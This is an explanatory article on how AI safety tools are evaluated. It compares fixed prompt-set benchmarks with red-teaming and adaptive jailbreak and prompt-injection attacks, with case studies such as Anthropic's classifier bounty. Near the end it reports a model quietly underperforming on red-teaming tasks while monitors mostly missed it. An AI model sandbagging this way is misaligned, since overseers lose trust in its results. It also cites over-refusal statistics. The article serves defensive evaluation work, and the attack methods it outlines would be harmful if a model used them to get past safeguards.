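# Limits of prompt-based evaluation for finding failures in AI safety tools

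## How AI safety tools are tested with sets of prompts

An AI safety tool is software that prevents or detects harmful behaviour by an AI system. Most of these tools protect large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Testers usually write or collect a list of prompts (the requests users send to a model), run the list through the tool and count the errors. A list used unchanged for every tool under test is called a fixed prompt set. Developers quote the resulting scores when they release a tool, and public leaderboards use them to rank tools.

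### Kinds of safety tool

Safety tools differ first of all in where they sit between the user, the model and the model's output.

A guard model is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It can check the user's prompt and block the request before the main model answers, or check the answer before the user sees it. Many guard models do both. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) also describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard that checks an answer piece by piece while the main model is still writing it. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason at length, lists a guard that can judge the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A company can also use a general-purpose model to label text instead of a specialised guard.

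In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an AI reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the AI against its own user. A prompt-injection detector checks that material before it reaches the model.

Trained refusals are part of the model itself, because developers train it to recognise harmful requests and turn them down. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls this a model-level defence. It calls filters system-level defences, since they leave the model unchanged. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to break its safety rules.

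Model-based monitors watch what an agent does. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, the monitor receives the user's original instruction, the agent's proposed actions and a view of the screen, then decides whether to allow or block the actions. Other monitors read the whole record of an agent's steps. *UniGuard* (2026) explains that one of them, AgentDoG, does this because some risks emerge only through tool use, feedback from the environment and several steps in a row.

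### The steps of a test

For example, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including both specialised guards and general-purpose models used as guards.

They began with a list of eleven categories of harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, self-harm and privacy, and aligned it with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The list limits every later step, because a harm outside it gets no prompts.

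The authors then assembled 100 prompts for each harm and 300 harmless ones. They usually wrote 30 of each hundred by hand, took 40 from older public sets and had a language model generate the other 30. This mixture is fairly typical of the field. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets from 2018 to 2024 and found that about half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 came from sentence templates. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 reused older data in whole or in part. Of all 144, 113 are in English only, and very few contain natural conversations between users and models. In *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons lists this lack of natural conversation among the limitations of its own test, which uses artificial single prompts and no sustained interaction.

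Each prompt then needs a label stating the verdict a correct tool would give. Two *BELLS-O* authors approved every prompt in the set for user requests and left out borderline content. This makes the labels clearer but excludes the cases on which a guard is most likely to err. Labels also depend on a policy about what a tool should flag. In a separate set of jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues labelled a harmless request as harmless even when it was written as a jailbreak. Under that rule, the commercial detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreak prompts and wrongly blocked 81.9% of the harmless ones. A tester who wanted to catch the jailbreak format itself would label those harmless requests as prompts to block, and many of the false alarms would count as correct detections.

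The tester then runs the tool on every prompt with the same settings. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) gave each of 1,445 prompts once to each of ten guard models, with the randomness of their output set low.

A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each output counts as a failure. For a guard model, a rule is often enough, since it only has to compare the guard's verdict with the label. Young still needed a fairly elaborate rule to read the verdicts of ten guards that phrase them differently. Free-text answers from a chatbot are harder to judge because the chatbot may refuse and then comply, or comply with a useless answer, and a judge can get these cases wrong.

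The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the tool lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Papers often call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate, or give a detection rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a guard model gives every prompt a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more likely harm, and the operator blocks every prompt that scores at or above some threshold. A tester runs 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through it. With invented numbers, the results at three thresholds might be these:

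| Threshold | Harmful, blocked (hits) | Harmful, let through (misses) | Harmless, blocked (false alarms) | Harmless, let through | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 188 | 12 | 36 | 164 | 6% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 30 | 10 | 190 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 140 | 60 | 2 | 198 | 30% | 1% |

The guard is the same in every row. Moving the threshold from 0.5 down to 0.3 catches 18 more harmful prompts and blocks 26 more harmless ones. Moving it up to 0.8 spares eight harmless users and lets another 30 harmful prompts through. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, and a tool that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero. (With only 200 prompts of each kind, both rates are also estimates with a margin of error.)

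A single score doesn't show the trade-off between catching harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones. Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the tool gets right, is 88%, 90% and 84.5% in the three rows, but it depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the tool. Young's set has 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones, so a tool that blocked everything would reach about 65%. Young's separate results for the two kinds show that the Llama Guard models tested handled 97% to 99% of harmless prompts correctly but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

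Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. The operator chooses whether to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which is close to setting a threshold. The Qwen Team scored both modes with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with misses and false alarms. On the public set Aegis, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, but on ToxicChat, another public set, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The team's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each set, so an operator who has to pick one mode would not get that score.

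An application can also have options besides blocking and allowing. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that returns a confidence score with its verdict, so an application can block high-confidence cases and send doubtful ones to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester picks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a set of filters from the AI company Anthropic, reports a false alarm rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26.05% on chemistry questions from a much harder one. A graduate chemist would therefore get more false alarms than a chemistry student using the same filters.

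### Testing the guard alone or the whole system

The tests described so far give the guard a prompt and record its verdict, so they don't require a chatbot. In a product, the guard is placed in front of a model, which may still refuse a harmful prompt that the guard misses.

In the example, the guard misses 30 of 200 harmful prompts at the threshold of 0.5. Suppose the main model alone would answer 20 of the 200. If the two fail independently, about three prompts should get through both (15% of 10% of 200), a miss rate of 1.5% for the system. But wording that gets past the guard may well get past the model too. If the guard misses all 20 prompts that the model would answer, the system's miss rate is 10%, the same as without the guard. Only testing the two together can distinguish these cases. False alarms also accumulate, because the system refuses a harmless prompt if either part does.

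Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how far the two kinds of test diverge. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven fairly small open-weight models. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 prompts drew one from all seven. Across 41,944 pairs of prompt and answer, the prompt's label matched the answer's label only about half the time. Part of this gap arises because some of the prompt sources use "malicious" for prompt injections and others use it for harmful requests. A guard that blocked exactly the prompts labeled malicious would score perfectly when tested alone, but most of its blocks would have prevented no harm in these seven models.

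Testers can use a guard-only test to find out whether the guard follows its labelling policy, and the result does not depend on the model behind it. They can use a whole-system test to find out what reaches the user, but that result applies only to the pairing of guard and model tested.

Published scores sometimes mix the effects of a model's training with those of the filters around it. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. The firm tested proprietary models through their developers' own online services, and open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. Refusals from the proprietary models may therefore have come from filters, whereas those from the open-weight models came only from training. This set-up suits the firm's stated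 aim of simulating what a motivated attacker would face, but it does not isolate the quality of trained refusals.

### Four prompt sets still in use

Four sets from 2023 and 2024 turn up again and again in this literature, and researchers were still running them in 2026.

AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), consists of a collection of harmful texts and a list of about 500 harmful instructions (520 in the version later papers use). For the instructions, it measures how often an attack gets a model to make any attempt to comply. Mishra and colleagues drew on it in October 2026.

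HarmBench, released in February 2024, contains 510 harmful behaviours in areas ranging from cybercrime to copyright. Of these, 400 are in text and 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues built it to compare automated attacks and defences, and used it to run 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. It measures the share of test cases in which a classifier judges that the model carried out the harmful behaviour.

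StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed its scoring in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* to measure how much an answer would help an attacker. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer gets the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) included the set in *A Safety Report*, their evaluation of GPT-5.2 and several other models.

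*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) mainly tests for false alarms, where a model refuses a safe prompt. It contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, introduced a Stanford leaderboard that runs the same five prompt sets, including HarmBench and XSTest, on every model. Its version of HarmBench gives each harmful request to the model directly, without the attacks that the original test adds, and uses a different judge, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which covers 81 models. In November 2025, six leading models scored between 0.40 and 0.98 on that version and between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest, according to the Future of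 Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

### Red-teaming, dataset audits and the question of trust

In red-teaming, people or programs search for failures and adapt their attempts to the tool's responses, so two tools rarely face the same inputs. The usual result is an attack success rate, which can be calculated per attempt or per goal. If a red team makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals and succeeds once on each of five, the rate is 0.5% of attempts and 50% of goals. In a dataset audit, the auditor systematically examines the examples and labels that developers use to train or test a tool, and may never run the tool. *Intent Laundering* (2026), for instance, counts the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and finds that openly alarming language, which real attackers seldom use, is overrepresented. Training data also needs auditing, because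 the Qwen Team found that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples was enough to shift a guard's verdicts on borderline prompts.

A developer can use all of these methods. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute lists both red-teaming and tests on existing datasets as evidence that developers might gather. The developer must then argue that the evidence is sufficient, but people who work on safety tools disagree about which evidence justifies trusting a tool. Some trust fixed prompt sets, others trust red-teaming, and others want an audit of the data before they believe either.

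## The case for fixed prompt sets

A company choosing a guard for its chatbot has dozens of options. Supporters of fixed prompt sets argue that the company can compare these guards only if someone tests them all on the same prompts under the same conditions. They also like these tests because they are inexpensive, outsiders can repeat them, and the results include false alarms, which testers who concentrate on attacks tend to neglect.

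### The same test for every tool

Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford created the HELM Safety leaderboard because published safety results were too sparse to compare models. In 2024 they looked for results on five well-known safety tests for 24 prominent models. Of the 120 possible pairings of model and test, only 17 had a full result for that version of the model, and 16 models had none. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo each had results on three tests, but the only test they shared was XSTest, which mainly measures needless refusals. Readers could hardly tell from these scores which of the two more readily helped with harmful requests. The group therefore ran all five tests on all 24 models.

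Identical prompts also reduce the role of luck. The guard in the worked example above missed 30 of 200 harmful prompts at its middle threshold. Suppose a rival misses 20. If the two guards had been tested on different lists of 200 prompts, the five-point gap would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 3.3 percentage points, so the rival might have had an easier list.

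If both guards faced the same list, only the prompts that one caught and the other missed help to separate them. With *b* prompts caught only by the rival, *c* caught only by the first guard and *n* prompts in all, the standard error of the gap is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. If the rival caught everything the first guard caught and ten more prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 points, less than a third of the five-point gap. Sharing a list helps less when the guards fail on different prompts. With 22 prompts caught only by the rival and 12 only by the first guard, the gap is still five points but the standard error is 2.9.

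The Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a test of AI agents that Arena, a company that ranks AI models, ran in December 2026. Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox cut off from the internet, and had other models judge whether the agent had helped. On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs, but the rate was 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Because both models faced the same requests, a harder list can't explain the difference.

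Repeated runs reveal compliance that a single run would miss. The average model complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries, and M3.1 Flash with 68.3%. Arena calls the ranking a preview. No live user pressed the agents further, and Arena has not yet tested proprietary models.

### Low cost, repetition and updates

A useful fixed set can be very small. *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 blunt prompts that almost any chatbot should refuse, covering five kinds of harm, including suicide and fraud. The researchers gave the prompts to 15 models, once with no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and once with a system prompt asking the model to be careful. The 3,000 answers were few enough for three trained annotators to read them all, and by majority vote they judged 20% unsafe.

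Keeping the prompts the same also made it possible to measure the effect of the careful instructions. Unsafe answers fell from 25% to 16% overall and from 50% to 15% for a model called Wizard-Mega. For Dolly v2 they rose from 69% to 73%, although a change of four prompts in a hundred may well be due to chance.

Vidgen and colleagues then used all 3,000 labelled answers to test five safety filters. GPT-4, given an instruction written for the purpose, did best, with 89% accuracy. The widely used Perspective API, which detects toxic comments, reached 72%, less than the roughly 80% that a filter would have scored by calling every answer safe.

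Developers change their tools often, and a fixed prompt set lets them check whether a change has damaged anything. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained open-weight models for legal, tax and journalistic work. They ran every model through the same software on identical prompts. On a test with adversarial prompts, their starting model, Qwen3.5, scored 95.9%. Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5 retrained to follow a different set of values, scored 78.8%, and the finished Thomson model scored 93.4%. On a test of political neutrality, the same three models scored 51.5%, 85.3% and 97.3%. A developer who ran only the neutrality test would have counted Snowdon as an improvement and missed the 17-point drop on adversarial prompts.

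Cisco, which sells security products for AI, wants developers to make such checks routine. It recommends that they publish the success rate of each family of attacks with every model release, and hold back a deployment if results get worse on the most important procedures and types of content.

Outsiders can repeat a fixed test if they have the prompts. The Stanford group complained in 2024 that nobody could corroborate the results of private evaluations, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had reported results for five models without naming them. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page now shows 81 models' answers to each prompt in the leaderboard's version of the 100 blunt prompts. Anyone who distrusts the judge can regrade those answers without paying to run the models.

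Some testers give up part of this openness to keep their prompts out of training data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results for each new model release on benchmarks whose items the company keeps private. Its chemical weapons benchmark covers 54 models and gives the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. That chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can compare the two figures, but they can't rerun the test, so they have to trust Gray Swan's results.

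### Counting false alarms

A red team looks for harmful inputs that a tool lets through and has little reason to look for harmless ones that it blocks. If a developer makes the tool stricter after each successful attack, the attack success rate falls, but the tool also refuses ordinary users more often, and nobody has counted those refusals. A fixed prompt set can include harmless prompts, so testers can count how many of them the tool refuses in every run.

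Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, pairs every adversarial prompt in its FORTRESS benchmark with a harmless counterpart. *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) explains that the company used the same design when it retrained NVIDIA's Nemotron models to resist misuse. It tested the models on both kinds of prompt before and after the retraining.

Even a paired test with excellent prompts can undercount false alarms because of how it's scored. Some providers run filters that block a prompt before the model sees it. On the FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs gives a blocked adversarial prompt a harm score of zero, but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A provider whose filter blocked everything would therefore get a perfect score on both measures.

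The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 also matches harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. It combines the firm's versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with its own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The firm chose harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking and the abuse of children, which makes it easier to agree on the correct answer to each prompt. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Companies may run into trouble in these omitted areas every day, and the firm plans to add them later.

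The index gives refusals more weight than helpful answers, and the choice of weight can change the order of the models, so two firms could run the same prompts and recommend different ones. To illustrate with invented numbers and weights, suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 95%. If refusals count double in a simple weighted average, A scores 92 and B scores 93. If they count triple, A scores 93.5 and B about 92.8.

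### Comparing guards on cost and speed

Waibl and colleagues object to combined scores, so *BELLS-O* reports detection rate, false alarm rate, delay and price separately. Their example is a guard that catches 95% of harmful content but costs a dollar per call and adds three seconds. An ordinary leaderboard would rank it just above a guard that catches 90% for a tenth of a cent in a tenth of a second, even though the first guard would be useless for most busy chatbots.

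They also wanted the test to be independent of guard vendors. None of them works for one, whereas an earlier index of 24 guards came from a company whose own products led most of the index's categories. To keep the timing fair, they called hosted guards from one fixed machine and sent prompts one at a time. They repeated the content-moderation tests five times and reported a 95% interval with every rate on their leaderboard.

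The best specialised guards and the best general-purpose models detected 93% to 96% of ordinary harmful content, with no significant difference between the two groups and similarly low false alarm rates. The typical specialised guard was about five times faster. For jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets, and fewer false alarms, but they were slower, and the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. Two dedicated detectors performed best on prompt injections.

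In an earlier version of the same benchmark, general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful beat the commercial guards. A buyer who relied on that result today would buy a slower system that, for content moderation, detects no more. Within a family of general-purpose models, the more capable ones didn't reliably detect more, although newer or larger ones raised fewer false alarms. These results would be hard to establish if each product had been tested on different prompts.

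### Tests built by function

In a functional test, each group of prompts isolates one ability, so a low score on a group points to a particular weakness. A developer can't tell from an overall miss rate what to fix.

HateCheck, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published in 2021, is a fixed set of short test cases for hate speech detectors, sorted into 29 groups. Some groups contain hate in a particular form, such as threats or slurs, and others contain harmless text that resembles it, such as posts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A detector that reacts to certain words may do well on a random sample of posts but fail nearly all the test cases that condemn hate. The average score on the sample would hide this failure because such posts are a small part of most samples.

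Some of the same researchers applied the idea to chatbots in XSTest. Its safe prompts fall into ten types, one of which uses words with both a violent and a harmless sense. Röttger and colleagues added unsafe prompts that resemble the safe ones, so a model can't do well by refusing whenever a prompt contains an alarming word or by answering everything.

A result from the 100 blunt prompts shows why the matching matters. Models gave unsafe answers to 23% of the prompts phrased as commands and 18% of those phrased as questions. Vidgen and colleagues did not conclude that phrasing caused the difference, because no request appeared in both forms. The commands may have asked for more harmful things.

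For the jailbreak set in *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues put each of 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless, through nine groups of known jailbreak techniques, which gave 6,406 usable prompts. Nearly every request appears in every group, so a guard that does badly on one group does so because of the disguise, not the subject. The disguised harmless requests exposed Lakera Guard's false alarms on anything written like a jailbreak. A functional test of this kind still covers only the functions its designers thought of.

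### What comparability costs

Testers who give every tool the same prompts have to leave some attacks out. Many of the strongest jailbreaks come from programs that try a prompt on a model, look at the response and revise the prompt, often many times. The finished prompt suits that model, so if a tester gives it to several guards, their scores depend partly on the model. If the tester reruns the program for each guard, the guards face different prompts and their scores are no longer comparable. Waibl and colleagues kept only standard patterns from these families of attack so that they could compare guards. They argue that a guard should block anything dangerous, whether or not it would work on a given model. This is a reasonable rule for comparing products, but the scores don't measure how a guard holds up against someone who adapts to it, which is the main concern of people who favour red-teaming.

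Testers sometimes leave out whole models. Chen and colleagues ran their adversarial test on open-weight models but left the results blank for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and other proprietary models. They judged a fair comparison impossible because these models run only on their developers' servers, where unknown safeguards may intervene. Artificial Analysis faced the same difficulty but tested proprietary models with their filters in place.

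Supporters of fixed sets are fairly open about how little a perfect score means. Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe answers to the 100 blunt prompts, and Vidgen and colleagues say this shows only that the test found no risks. They defend the set as a first check because a failure is informative. A model that explains how to make a bomb when asked outright will probably do no better with a subtler request.

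Fixed sets also become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS marks the 100 blunt prompts, XSTest and the leaderboard's version of Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench as saturated, meaning that so many models score near the top that the results barely separate them. A developer can still use a saturated set to catch an update that breaks something, but it does little to help a buyer judge which of two good models is safer.

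Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page describes 995 items from conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's models. The leaderboard reuses them as fixed prompts, so every new model can be tested on the same human attacks at almost no cost. But the people who wrote them were responding to a different model, and they can't change their approach when a new one refuses.

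## The case for red-teaming

A person who wants a harmful answer will try something else after a safety tool blocks their first attempt, but recorded attacks don't change in response to being blocked. Supporters of red-teaming therefore want testers to judge a tool by how well it withstands someone who keeps trying to get past it.

### Averages and worst cases

The score on a fixed prompt set is an average over one list of prompts, but an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of getting past the tool, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tool that blocks 98% of attempts would then have an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred.

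Attackers also choose what to try. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests, can reuse it. A fixed set of thousands of prompts may include only a handful of examples of the method, or none, so the jailbreak hardly affects the average score.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the strictest version of this argument in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They want developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. The first assumption goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Under these assumptions, a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the limitations of a particular attacker. They do not consider a defence really secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours.

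This reasoning is most persuasive where a single successful attack can do great damage, as with instructions for a weapon. One failure can also have large consequences for the developer. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The argument is weaker for cases like a chatbot's answers to distressed users. Most of these users aren't trying to get around safeguards, so an average over realistic prompts is closer to what the operator needs to know.

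### Adversarial examples

The case for red-teaming also rests on a decade of broken defences. In 2013 and 2014, researchers described adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify them. Many of the early examples were images. Other researchers published defences at leading conferences, and critics regularly broke them with variants of simple, well-known attacks. The defences had often looked strong because their inventors had tested them only against fixed attacks or attacks that used little computing power. Two of the critics, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*.

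Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. They say developers reuse jailbreak prompts that worked on some earlier model, or run a generic attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence, and they consider this worse than the practice of ten years earlier. In October 2025 they reported attacking 12 recent defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

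The gap between ready-made and adaptive attacks was widest where the original test was easiest to pass. Against two defences that protect an agent by rearranging or marking the text it reads, a benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an attack that adapted to the defence succeeded over 95% of the time. The researchers checked by hand that these successes were real and not scoring errors. Agents that browse the web did no better a year later. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of about 92% across 21 set-ups when the attack could adapt.

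Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, using the attack they thought most likely to beat it. This is a sound way to disprove a claim of robustness, but it does not show how well a commercial product resists attacks when its developer combines several defences and watches for repeated attempts.

### Trying again

In adaptive testing, the tester tries an input, observes what the tool does, revises the input and repeats until an input causes a failure or the budget runs out. The budget is part of the result, because finding no failure in 3,000 hours is much stronger evidence of reliability than finding none in ten attempts.

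Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured what the repetition adds. They took 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and tested the same defences twice on two small open-weight models. In the first test, each behaviour came with one fixed prompt. In the second, another language model wrote the prompts and had up to ten attempts at each behaviour. These are the attack success rates, as a share of behaviours, for the model Qwen2.5-7B:

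| Defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| User's text marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Both, plus a check on the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The strongest defence removed about 71% of the successful attacks on the fixed prompts and about 39% of those by the persistent attacker. The four options ranked in the same order on both tests, so a buyer who used the fixed test only to choose between them would have chosen correctly. On the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed test put two of the options in the wrong order.

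The attacker's first attempts succeeded about as often as the fixed prompts, within seven percentage points, and the increase came from later attempts. If every behaviour had been equally easy to elicit, ten attempts with a 34% success rate each would have elicited 98% of the behaviours from the undefended model. The actual figure was 74.3%, so some behaviours are much harder to elicit than others, and the simple formula overstates how much repeated attempts help.

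Bayoumi and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker never saw the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed. On a sample of 100 behaviours, the attacker still succeeded on 70 with no defence and on 41 with the strongest defence. Most of its advantage in this experiment therefore came from trying again rather than from reading the tool's replies. A fixed set with ten varied prompts per behaviour might have captured much of that advantage. The attacker was a small model, and a more capable one may learn more from the replies.

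### Who does the searching

Experts are best at finding failures that require understanding how the safeguards work together. Britain's AI Security Institute has a red team that works with several developers. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections during testing so that the team could examine others separately. The team included biosecurity specialists, who can judge whether an answer would help an attacker. Few people have these skills, and each test takes a lot of their time.

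Public competitions bring in people with very different ideas. Nasr and colleagues ran one with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on one of the 12 defences and 178 on another. People succeeded in every scenario where they were compared with a ready-made attack, which succeeded in none. Gray Swan, which runs such competitions regularly, reports that only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever broke any of the 26 models they attacked. A large crowd is useful mainly because it is more likely to include the few people who are good at this.

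Bounties pay people to find a particular kind of serious failure, and can run for as long as a product is on sale. Anthropic has an ongoing programme that pays for universal jailbreaks. It also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and to give people who come across a public jailbreak a legitimate place to report it. A bounty turns up little outside its definition of a failure. To interpret a lack of reports, the developer needs to know how many capable people were trying.

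Automated testers can cover far more requests than people can. The Italian institute AI4I ran four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Franco (2026) describes the software, which sets an attacking model against a target model, scores the answers and logs every attempt. A panel of three other models rechecked each apparent success. In AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the models stopped nearly all the attacks that used a fixed disguise, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted, so a tester who tried only fixed disguises would have found almost nothing wrong.

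Developers also use automated attacks to find weaknesses they can fix. OpenAI ran intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and used the results to extend the coverage of GPT-5.6's safeguards. It then worked on the model's own refusals. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is again a fixed test, so it shows that the newer model handles that set better, but not how long either model would hold up against a new search for jailbreaks.

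In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still rated human testers above programs, which they found slow, computationally demanding and hard to tune. With images, by contrast, programs that needed little computation beat any human. The human advantage in testing language models may be shrinking. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Human experts also automate much of their work. When one chatbot refused AISI's red team, they used their own software to send it thousands of prompts until it complied, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

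Automated testing is reliable only if the tester tries its best, and developers can't assume it will. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model quietly underperformed on red-teaming and similar safety research tasks, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If such a model finds no weakness in a safety tool, the tool may still have one.

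### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers with a large prompt set and also let outsiders attack them. One classifier checks the user's requests and the other checks the model's answers. The company trained both on artificial examples it generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks of the time and some designed to get around classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4%, or about 440, succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

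Anthropic had already run a bounty on an earlier prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it. They could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list. Nobody found one. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic revised it. The bounty result therefore applies to a different system from the one that scored 4.4%.

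Anthropic tested the revised approach in a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The other two had needed methods that didn't meet its definition. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

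Nobody could have predicted this outcome from the 4.4% score. The 440 or so successful prompts might have been scattered successes from dozens of unreliable methods, or they might have included one method that worked nearly every time. The average would be the same in both cases, but the risks would be very different. The demonstration showed which was true, but if Anthropic had closed it after five days, the company would have reported that nobody had passed.

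Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants straight away whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But a real attacker isn't limited to a week.

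Further attacks on the classifiers exposed two broad kinds of weakness, and in 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. It replaces the two separate checks with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. This version cut human red-teamers' successes by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic then added a first check that needs little computing power and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The finished system adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

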